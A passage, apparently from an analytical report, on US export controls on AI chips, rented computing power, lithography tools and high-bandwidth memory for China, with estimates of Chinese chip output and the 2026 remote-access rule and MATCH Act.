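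More than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon now lists as linked to the Chinese military, although it had formally listed only Tencent at the time of the approvals. Some smaller buyers were obscure. Dhar writes in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that New York Times reporters visited the China offices of two approved companies and found them empty.

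Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by May. In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then, the main obstacle was that China was withholding import approval. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November 2026, says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the previous few months, and an unknown number had arrived by indirect routes.

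Nvidia's accounts give a rough upper limit for direct sales. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Such sales were less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the previous quarter, so the total for the two quarters was probably less than $3.5 billion. At about $27,000 per H200, that would buy at most 130,000 chips, and some of the money may have been for other models or for chips still outside the mainland. Tens of thousands of H200s, and perhaps a little over 100,000, had therefore probably reached mainland China through approved channels by late 2026.

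The revenue figure is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile, which would be worth about $16 billion at the same price. Nvidia may not have counted most of those chips as sales to China, or Reuters' sources may have overstated the number of chips. If their number is right, the stockpile has almost as much arithmetic capacity as IFP expected all of China's chipmakers to produce in 2026.

On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. An eight-chip H200 server already cost more than 6 million yuan there, three times as much as a year earlier. Chinese officials had told companies they could buy some H200s for training but should use domestic chips for inference, where the Ascend's disadvantage is smaller.

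Chinese companies have also gone back to buying larger numbers of slower chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker but comply with the export rules, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. If each card's memory bandwidth is just below the reported April 2025 limit of 1,400 GB/s, the cards together would have about as much bandwidth as a million H20s.

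## Limits on total computing power instead of on each chip

Governments can respond directly to buyers who make up for slow chips with larger numbers by setting a legal limit on the chips' total performance. Replacing one fast chip with seven slow ones then gains the buyer nothing. The United States has tried this in three main ways: a control on supercomputers in 2022, allowances for countries and buyers in January 2025, and a limit in November 2026 on the computing power that data centres provide to Chinese companies. The 50% cap on H200 shipments is a smaller example.

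### The supercomputer control of 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer as a system with a combined peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second) within 41,600 cubic feet, or about 1,180 cubic metres. That is roughly 600 square metres of floor filled with racks two metres tall. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into such a system in China. This control also applies to slower chips, including those well below the 3A090 thresholds.

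About 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit threshold. The number needed to reach the 32-bit threshold depends on how one reads "32 bits". With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it takes about 3,000 H100s. But Nvidia's chips also have a faster format called TF32, which takes in 32-bit numbers and multiplies them at lower precision. If TF32 counts, about 400 H100s are enough. The Institute for Progress seems to have counted it when it put the threshold for H20s at about 2,700 chips. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s reaches about two-thirds of the 32-bit threshold with ordinary arithmetic, but five times the threshold with TF32.

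The control's weak point is its use of volume, which makes it a limit on how densely an operator packs computing power. On a literal reading, an operator could stay below the threshold by leaving more space between racks. Under the 64-bit threshold, 10,000 H100s would need about 4,000 square metres, a little over half a football pitch. Measured by their TF32 performance, they would need about 15,000 square metres. Light in optical fibre crosses a hall of that size in less than a microsecond, so the extra distance would barely slow a training run.

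The 500 data centres that the Institute for Progress thought Chinese companies would need for their H20s could therefore be 500 well-spaced groups of racks on a few large sites. BIS might object that the groups form a single system, but the definition still measures performance within a fixed volume. The definition fits even less well when the machines are in different cities, since BIS has excluded computers that communicate over the internet.

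### Allowances under the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a January 2025 rule, counted what each country and company bought, no longer taking into account how the machines were arranged. It would have required a licence to send top-tier 3A090 chips anywhere in the world, but with looser requirements for favoured destinations. Eighteen close allies could have imported freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, would have stayed under the existing restrictions, and most other countries would have had an allowance measured in TPP.

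The standard allowance was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Three other provisions would have modified it:

- A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using up the country's allowance.
- A company that met strict security conditions could build up to about 5 billion TPP, or 320,000 H100s, in one country by the end of 2027.
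- A trusted company from the United States or a close ally could build data centres in many countries under one general authorisation, but had to limit how much of its computing power it placed outside those allied countries.

For the last group, BIS set the limit at 25% of the company's aggregate TPP. Applicants for licences to export to capped countries added up the TPP of every chip and filed a separate application for each country, according to CustomsMobile, which reproduces the regulations.

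A limit of this kind removes most of the advantage of using larger numbers of slower controlled chips, since two chips with half the TPP use up as much of the allowance as one chip with the full TPP. But it would not have affected chips below the licensing threshold, so a country that had used its whole allowance could still have imported any number of H20s.

The US chipmakers' trade association, SIA (2025), complained that the government wrote the rule without formally consulting industry and calibrated it poorly. Companies never had to comply with the caps, because BIS gave up enforcing the rule just before the May 2025 compliance date. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026.

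### The November 2026 rule

While the status of the Diffusion Rule was unsettled, Chinese companies could still rent chips that they could not buy. According to an analysis in National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to China. Smugglers probably diverted some of the chips too, but renting appeared to be legal.

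BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "AI" because an executive order changed the government's terminology. The new term does not refer to a more capable kind of system.

The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to certain companies. It covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case.

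A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever uses them, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to divert them. US-headquartered companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

### What 12 million aggregate TPP can do

According to National Law Review, it takes 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s to exceed the threshold. With Nvidia's GB200 racks, it takes five.

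For 16-bit work, dividing the sum by 16 gives the combined arithmetic rate in trillions of operations per second:

operations = (aggregate TPP ÷ 16) × 10^12 × utilisation × seconds

At 40% utilisation, 12 million TPP gives about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. The table compares this with the Diffusion Rule's allowances and with the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3.

| | Aggregate TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Operations in 90 days |
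|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 threshold | 12 million | 758 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Diffusion Rule, yearly purchases without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s | 32.4 million | 2,048 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Diffusion Rule, standard country allowance | 790 million | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

A Chinese developer renting just under the threshold at 40% utilisation would need about 143 days for the main stage of V3's training, and more than three years for the earlier example run of 3 × 10^25 operations. The threshold therefore rules out the largest training runs at a single data centre, but still allows research, smaller models and a lot of inference. Based on the upper limits calculated earlier for long texts, 758 H100s could generate up to about 1.7 million tokens per second from a 70-billion-parameter model.

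The threshold doesn't depend on how long the chips are used, so a company that rents 2,000 H100s for three months exceeds it, while one that rents 700 all year does not, even though the 700 chips do more computation in total.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and expects it to affect more companies than the Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance would have. The two are hard to compare because the older figure applied to a buyer's yearly purchases, whoever used the chips, while the new one applies only to capacity that Chinese and other listed companies use. If a data centre had 100,000 H100s but no such customers, none of its capacity would count towards the new threshold.

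The limit is low in physical terms. Five GB200 racks draw about 0.7 megawatts and fit in one room. BIS guidance from May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Five racks inside a large commercial data centre are much harder to detect than a large training site.

### Whether slower chips count towards the sum

The licence requirement applies only to exports of items in 3A090 and 4A090 and a few related entries. It covers chips in the lower tier of 3A090, which need only advance notice for China, but not separately shipped HBM. A data centre that contains only chips below the thresholds in these entries can therefore rent out any number of them without triggering the requirement. It would take 5,068 H20s to provide 12 million TPP, but even 50,000 would not require a licence under this provision.

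A data centre that mixes both kinds of chip is the harder case. For example, a centre might rent 5,000 H20s (11.84 million TPP) to Chinese customers and order 20 H100s for the same customers. If the H20s count, the order takes the centre over the threshold. If they do not, the centre's total is only about 317,000 TPP.

WilmerHale describes aggregate TPP as the sum of the "advanced chips and listed equipment" in a group, which would leave the H20s out, while National Law Review describes it as the sum of all the chips. WilmerHale's narrower reading seems more likely because it matches the licence requirement, and because the Diffusion Rule's 25% limit also counted only chips that met the control thresholds.

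If that is right, the rule stops Chinese companies from accumulating controlled chips but not compliant ones. BIS can still respond by notifying companies individually that they need a licence for "specified" items.

The gap matters most for chips like the H20, which BIS restricted by letter without changing the 3A090 thresholds. A Chinese company has no special reason to rent a chip in a Malaysian data centre if it can import the same chip freely, but renting there could be worthwhile if the chip needs a licence for China and falls outside 3A090.

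### Linked data centres

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing its chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Digital links count as well as physical ones. The supercomputer control, by contrast, ignores machines outside a fixed volume.

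Cloud companies connect most of their sites in this way, so many may have to treat their worldwide network as one data centre. Morrison Foerster suggests they consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

The definition works less well when the sites belong to unrelated operators. A Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s from each of eight companies and use low-communication training to combine them. In 90 days, the 6,000 chips could perform about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, eight times what the threshold seems to allow. BIS could argue that the training run links the sites, but each operator might not know that the others were involved.

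An older control partly closes this gap. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now says that this includes a Chinese company that remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's total computing power. There is no minimum size, so a company that rents 60 of the 100 H100s in a small centre comes under the older control. A company that rents 800 of 10,000 comes under the new control, and one that rents 700 of 10,000 comes under neither. To avoid both controls, the developer in the example would therefore also have to use no more than half of the computing power at each of its eight suppliers.

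### Changes of use and customer checks

Chip thresholds apply when a chip is shipped, but the new rule continues to apply afterwards. If a data centre imports chips for local customers and later starts providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, and whoever owns or operates the chips needs a licence, even if the operator took no part in the original import. *De minimis* rules normally exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but not when the operator knows about the prohibited use.

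An exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge", which in export law includes being aware that something is highly likely. To show that it lacked knowledge, the exporter must get details of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that exporters who ship without a licence must, in some circumstances, warn the recipient that later changes of use require permission.

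The checks also extend to customers' customers. Holland & Knight point out that the rule covers a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A Singapore start-up that rents chips and sells access to its chatbot in China could be covered, and the data centre may not know where the start-up's users are.

### The recommender exemption and the 90-day deadline

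The new data-centre control exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social network users. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. To qualify, a system can only rank, filter or suggest, not generate new content, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS.

The exemption for recommender systems spares a large and mostly harmless use, but it depends entirely on what software the chips run. Chips that rank videos can be switched to training a language model the same day, and inspecting the hardware would not reveal which task they were doing. Recommender systems also increasingly include generative models, so a shopping site could lose its exemption by upgrading its recommender.

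Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. Nothing has been shipped or transferred in these cases, and the customer may not have changed, so it is unclear whether continuing the service without a licence would itself be illegal or would only make it harder to buy chips in future.

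### What regulators need to know

An official enforcing a chip threshold needs a specification sheet, and the chip's destination and buyer. Enforcing the three kinds of total limit takes progressively more information:

| | Supercomputer control | Diffusion Rule allowances | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it adds up | Arithmetic rate at 64 or 32 bits | TPP of controlled chips | TPP provided to listed companies |
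| Where it draws the boundary | A volume of space | A country or company | A data centre and those linked to it |
| Chips below 3A090 | Count | Do not count | Probably do not count |
| Main information needed | Layout of the finished system | Total purchases | Customers, their owners, network links and use |
| When it applies | At export or transfer | At export and when chips move | At export and whenever the use changes |

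Foreign companies with a commercial reason to keep Chinese customers hold much of the information needed for the newest rule. BIS relies on exporters instead of requiring meters on the chips or inspections of every data centre. Exporters risk penalties and can refuse to supply a data centre that will not answer questions. That gives Nvidia and server makers leverage over any operator that wants more chips, but much less over one that has all the chips it needs.

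The amount of checking will also grow as chips improve. At the reported price of $53,000 for a B300, it takes about $12 million worth of chips to exceed the threshold. If the TPP available for that money keeps rising and BIS does not change the threshold, operators of ever smaller data centres will have to investigate their customers.

National Law Review notes that the rule also does not cover Chinese companies that rent from American data centres, because chips installed in the United States have not been exported. US authorities can at least investigate those data centres more easily than ones abroad.

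### The dispute over legal authority

Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces BIS's earlier view of rented computing power to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that the customer receives only the results of a calculation, not goods, software or technology.

WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS the authority for every part of the new rule. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have expanded its powers to cover cloud access, but the bill has not become law. Critics can reasonably ask why BIS wanted the bill if it already had the power.

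BIS calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls. That argument is fairly strong for new shipments, because the exporter is sending a physical chip abroad and BIS has long restricted exports based on their intended use, as it did with supercomputers. The argument is weaker for a chip that has been in Malaysia for two years, when the only change is who logs in to it. Calling that change a transfer within the country stretches the ordinary meaning of "transfer", since the operator keeps the chip.

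BIS's claim about the past is even more contentious. It says that the 2023 control has always covered data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user, and that companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable, and National Law Review treats this claim as retroactive. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS warned only that supplying data centres that train models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. A company reading that warning could easily have concluded that ordinary commercial renting was legal.

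Government agencies may also have disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The press release from BIS (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of such disagreement.

By early December 2026, most of the detailed public analysis had come from law firms, whose clients have to comply with the rule. The firms generally agree that it closes a real gap and creates a heavy burden, and Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites the points most worth challenging. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Operators of existing data centres then have four more weeks to obtain their licences, so they will probably have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the threshold.

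## Controls on manufacturing tools and memory compared with chip thresholds

Limits on chip exports and rented computing power do not cover the chips that China designs and makes for itself. The United States tries to limit the number of these chips by controlling China's access to chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese factories need. Making up for slow chips with larger numbers takes a lot of factory output, so these controls largely determine how far China can do it.

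### Lithography and repeated patterning

A factory builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine, or scanner, shines light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch or deposit material along the resulting pattern. The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

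Half-pitch is the width of one line in a pattern of equal lines and gaps. Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ is a factor that engineers can reduce to about 0.25 at best.

The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, called immersion scanners, focus light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a film of water and can print a half-pitch of about 38 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print a half-pitch of about 13 nanometres. The tightest wiring in a 7-nanometre-class chip (the "7" is a trade name) has a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres, so printing it in one exposure requires an EUV scanner.

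Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV scanners. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch government blocked the first sale to China in 2019, under heavy US pressure. Chinese factories turned to DUV scanners instead, spent more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026, and now have more than 300.

A DUV scanner can make finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, with each pass filling in lines between the earlier ones. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes its 7-nanometre-class chips this way. The repeated exposures take a lot of scanner time. A scanner that exposes 275 wafers per hour and runs 75% of the time would finish about 3,000 wafers per month if each wafer needed 50 exposures, or about 7,400 if each needed 20.

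The passes also have to line up to within a few nanometres, and errors accumulate. If 30 extra steps each ruined 1% of the chips, the factory would lose 26% of them.

Even so, a ban on new scanners would probably take years to have much effect, because China already has more than 300. Many of them presumably make older kinds of chip, but at 3,000 wafers each, just 20 scanners could handle 60,000 wafers a month.

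### Good chips per wafer

Many of the dies on a finished wafer do not work. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die escapes them all shrinks exponentially with its area:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

IFP cites reports that put yields for Huawei's Ascend chips between 5% and 20%, compared with a likely 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to the research group Epoch AI, Huawei shrank its dies from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950, probably to improve yield. The table assumes 0.31 defects per square centimetre, which gives the larger die a yield near the middle of IFP's range for Ascend chips.

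| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Die area (mm²) | 665 | 400 |
| Whole dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 13% | 29% |
| Good dies per wafer | 10 | 41 |
| Chips per wafer, with two dies each | 5 | 21 |
| TPP per chip | 12,500 | 8,000 |
| H100 equivalents per wafer, by TPP | 4.0 | 10.5 |

The 950 has 64% of the 910C's TPP, but a wafer of 950s provides 2.6 times as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs. With no defects, the advantage would be only 14%. On a process with many defects, a designer therefore gets more computing power per wafer by making a larger number of slower chips.

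The figures are only illustrative, because the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC made many of the real 910C dies, Huawei can salvage some defective dies by disabling cores, and packaging ruins some good ones.

At 21 chips per wafer, making a million 950s in a year takes about 4,000 wafers per month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre-class and better chips at 45,000 wafers per month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives a lower figure of about 30,000 for all Chinese factories in 2025, and a target of more than 500,000 by 2030. Making a million 950s in a year would take about an eighth of the lower 2025 figure.

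Huawei's AI chips have to share that capacity with phone chips and with chips from rivals such as Cambricon, which aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware also cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to make, from starting the wafer to finishing the packaged chip, so wafers started in the second half of a year add nothing to that year's output.

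Tool controls also make each chip slower. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last through 2030.

### The tool rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

BIS introduced its first broad tool controls in October 2022, in the same rule as the chip thresholds. The rule added certain machines to the export control list, restricted other American goods destined for advanced chip factories in China, and required US citizens and residents to get permission before helping those factories. A factory counted as advanced if it made logic chips with non-planar transistors or at 16 nanometres or below, or memory chips past similar limits.

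A year later, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* controlled more types of machine and extended the licence requirement to other arms-embargoed countries. It also removed the *de minimis* exemption for one class of scanner, so even a small amount of American content could bring a Dutch machine under US law.

Companies complained that foreign competitors would take their business, and that customers would "design out" American parts to avoid the rules. BIS replied that the security concerns were too urgent to wait for a multilateral agreement, and that its licensing policy now took account of whether buyers could easily replace an American product. Another commenter warned that Chinese factories could resell their machines to military suppliers. BIS answered that such transfers already needed permission and that toolmakers usually have staff on site.

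In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) claimed authority over more foreign-made tools, including some that merely contain chips made with US technology. It also covered the software keys that unlock controlled equipment and design programs. A companion rule added Chinese chip factories and toolmakers to the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted organisations.

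The rules leave large gaps. Patel and colleagues write that the United States routinely exempts Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, expecting their governments to adopt matching controls, but those controls often come six months later or not at all. Chinese companies use the delay to stockpile tools. ASML's NXT:1980 scanner can make 7-nanometre-class chips, yet ASML could still sell it to China in 2025, even to some SMIC sites.

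### The limit on HBM

The December 2024 rule also added HBM to ECCN 3A090. It controls stacks with a memory bandwidth density, or bandwidth divided by area, above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. As with performance density for processors, dividing by area prevents suppliers from avoiding the limit by selling smaller stacks.

The 910C's eight memory stacks provide 3,200 GB/s, or 400 GB/s each. If a stack covers about 110 mm², its bandwidth density is 3.6 GB/s per mm², well above the limit. The stacks in Nvidia's B300 provide 1,000 GB/s each and have a density of more than 8 GB/s per mm². The limit therefore covers even memory that is several years behind the best.

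HBM packaged with a processor counts as part of that processor. Patel and colleagues report that some suppliers took advantage of this by sending China non-functional chips with HBM attached, though they believe this trade has stopped.

A larger amount of memory reached China legally, before exporters had to comply with the control. BIS announced the control on 2 December 2024 but gave exporters until 31 December to comply. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, more than half of the 13 million that China obtained in total. Seven million stacks are enough for 875,000 910Cs, more than the 653,000 they think Huawei made in all of 2025.

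They consider HBM the main bottleneck in Chinese AI chip production. As evidence, they note that in trade talks, Chinese negotiators asked the United States to relax HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

### How many chips China makes

Estimates for 2025 mostly agree on the number of Ascends, but those for 2026 vary widely:

| Estimator | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
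| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, with Chinese HBM alone |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Wall Street Journal's sources | About 750,000 | 1.5 million |
| Five analysts collected by IFP | 1–4% of US output by computing power | 1–2% |

Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to roughly double production of its 910C AI chip in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

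Patel and colleagues expected output to fall once the foreign HBM ran out, and they dismissed ordinary memory as too slow for the leading models. Huawei then designed the 950PR around ordinary memory for processing prompts, which needs less bandwidth. That makes the higher estimates for 2026 more convincing, but both rely on reports that Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of the new chips, so they are not independent.

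Epoch AI's estimate shows how much depends on memory. The last column converts its chip counts to H100 equivalents using TPP.

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
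| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, it would be 6%. Chips with foreign HBM account for more than 40% of Huawei's total, and those with Chinese HBM equal about 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

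The estimate may be somewhat high if Huawei finishes few 950DTs in time. If it finishes none, its share would be about 3%. But other Chinese designers add to the total. IFP cites a Bernstein estimate that they made half as many chips as Huawei in 2025. If they also produced half as much computing power, China's output would be about 6% of Nvidia's.

聯合新聞網 also reports Bernstein's estimate that China had 14% of America's AI computing power in 2025. This estimate is hard to compare with the figures above because it probably includes imported chips.

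China's HBM production is growing quickly, mainly at the memory maker CXMT. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these give Nvidia a lead in total computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would therefore be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, that figure would rise to 11%.

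Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, told investors that the only serious weakness of Chinese AI chips was a shortage of manufacturing capacity, according to 聯合新聞網. He expected the shortage to ease substantially in about five years and attributed it more to advanced chip factories than to memory.

### TSMC's dies and the foundry rules

Chinese companies can have their chips made abroad if a foreign factory accepts their orders. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Particle News reports that analysts believe the dies came through an intermediary, the chip designer Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after investigators found one of the dies in a Huawei product.

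A 910C contains two of these dies, so each die has about 6,250 TPP. That is above the 4,800 threshold, so the dies were covered, but TSMC did not know what it was making or for whom. If Huawei put all the dies into 910Cs, they would provide about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's entire production in 2026.

In the January 2025 foundry rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained why performance thresholds are hard to apply when chips are being manufactured. A factory may have no right to examine a customer's design, and even with the design it may struggle to predict the finished chip's performance. A customer could also order dies that raise no concern individually, then have another company package several of them together to combine their performance in a single chip.

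BIS therefore decided to rely on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which manufacturers can check. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, under the rule BIS presumes that any advanced logic chip from a contract factory or packaging company is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a, which needs a licence. The manufacturer can overcome this presumption if BIS has approved the designer, if the designer meets set criteria to count as "authorised", or if an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

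BIS relaxed these rules in April 2026, when a notice in the Federal Register gave designers until 31 December to apply for approval. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule then tightened them by narrowing the options for chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still used shell companies in 2025 to have TSMC make its data-centre CPUs and network switches. If so, Huawei could use more SMIC wafers for its Ascend AI chips.

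### The dispute over DUV scanners in 2026

In April 2026, members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would restrict DUV scanners much more tightly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban sending immersion scanners anywhere in China and create a presumption of denial for sales and servicing to five named companies, including SMIC, CXMT and Huawei. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States imposed them through its foreign direct product rule.

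Lawmakers say that controls on whole companies, rather than particular factories, would stop companies from buying machines for older factories and later moving them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

The servicing provision could matter most because China already has so many scanners. American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says that both companies keep full-time staff there to calibrate machines and replace parts. It reports that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without those staff. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) suggests that yields would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months.

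ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop running. Many of the service engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly, and a Beijing company might replace the scanners' lasers. Spare parts would probably be a bigger problem than labour.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limits on immersion scanners might slow China but would not stop it from building its own, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. A Chinese alternative is already in production, and CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026) cites plans for five DUV scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. If the first five worked as well as the ASML scanner in the earlier example, they could process 15,000 wafers per month, though early models are unlikely to perform that well.

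The Dutch government has rejected the bill as an attack on its right to set its own export policy. Dassen warned that a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14% to 15%. That figure must include lost sales of new machines, because servicing revenue in China is usually estimated at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year.

On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had softened the servicing ban, so companies would instead need US permission to service restricted machines. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

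### The two kinds of control side by side

| | Chip thresholds | Tool and memory controls |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of effect | Almost immediate for new shipments | About a year for HBM, several years for scanners |
| What officials measure | The score of a finished chip | The type of machine or memory, and what a factory makes |
| Dependence on allies | Fairly low, though foreign factories must check orders | High, especially on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea |
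| Main leakage | Smuggling, rented chips and disguised designs | Stockpiling, re-exports and transfers between factories |
| Cost to exporters | Mostly Nvidia's sales to China | About 20% of ASML's 2026 sales and over 40% at some Japanese suppliers |
| Effect on domestic industry | More demand for Chinese AI chips | Fewer Chinese AI chips, more demand for Chinese tools |

Chip thresholds work quickly because buyers constantly need new chips. The H20 licence requirement stopped sales almost at once. Controls on manufacturing tools take longer to have an effect because scanners last for many years, and a factory that can no longer buy them can keep using the ones it has. The effect of blocking exports of EUV scanners in 2019 became clear only later, as TSMC moved to processes that SMIC could not match.

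A regulator can have a finished chip tested in a laboratory, but a lithography scanner that makes chips for cars can also make AI chips. The regulator therefore has to know what each factory makes with the scanner or ban it for everyone. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the exception among the manufacturing controls because its performance can be measured, as a processor's can, and it has few uses outside high-performance computing.

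Controls on tools depend more on allies than controls on chips do, because American companies do not make the most important tools, while Nvidia and AMD design the leading AI chips and TSMC has strong reasons to keep US customers. The December 2024 rule gave BIS a legal basis to control more Dutch and Japanese machines, but using it against allied governments would have serious drawbacks. IO+ also expects China to retaliate, for example by limiting exports of raw materials.

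A smuggled chip adds one chip to China's supply. With the yield and throughput assumed above, one extra immersion scanner could help make enough 950s each year to equal almost 380,000 H100s, provided the factory had enough other machines and memory. A diverted scanner can therefore do far more damage than a smuggled chip, although scanners need regular maintenance and chips need very little.

### Relying on one or both

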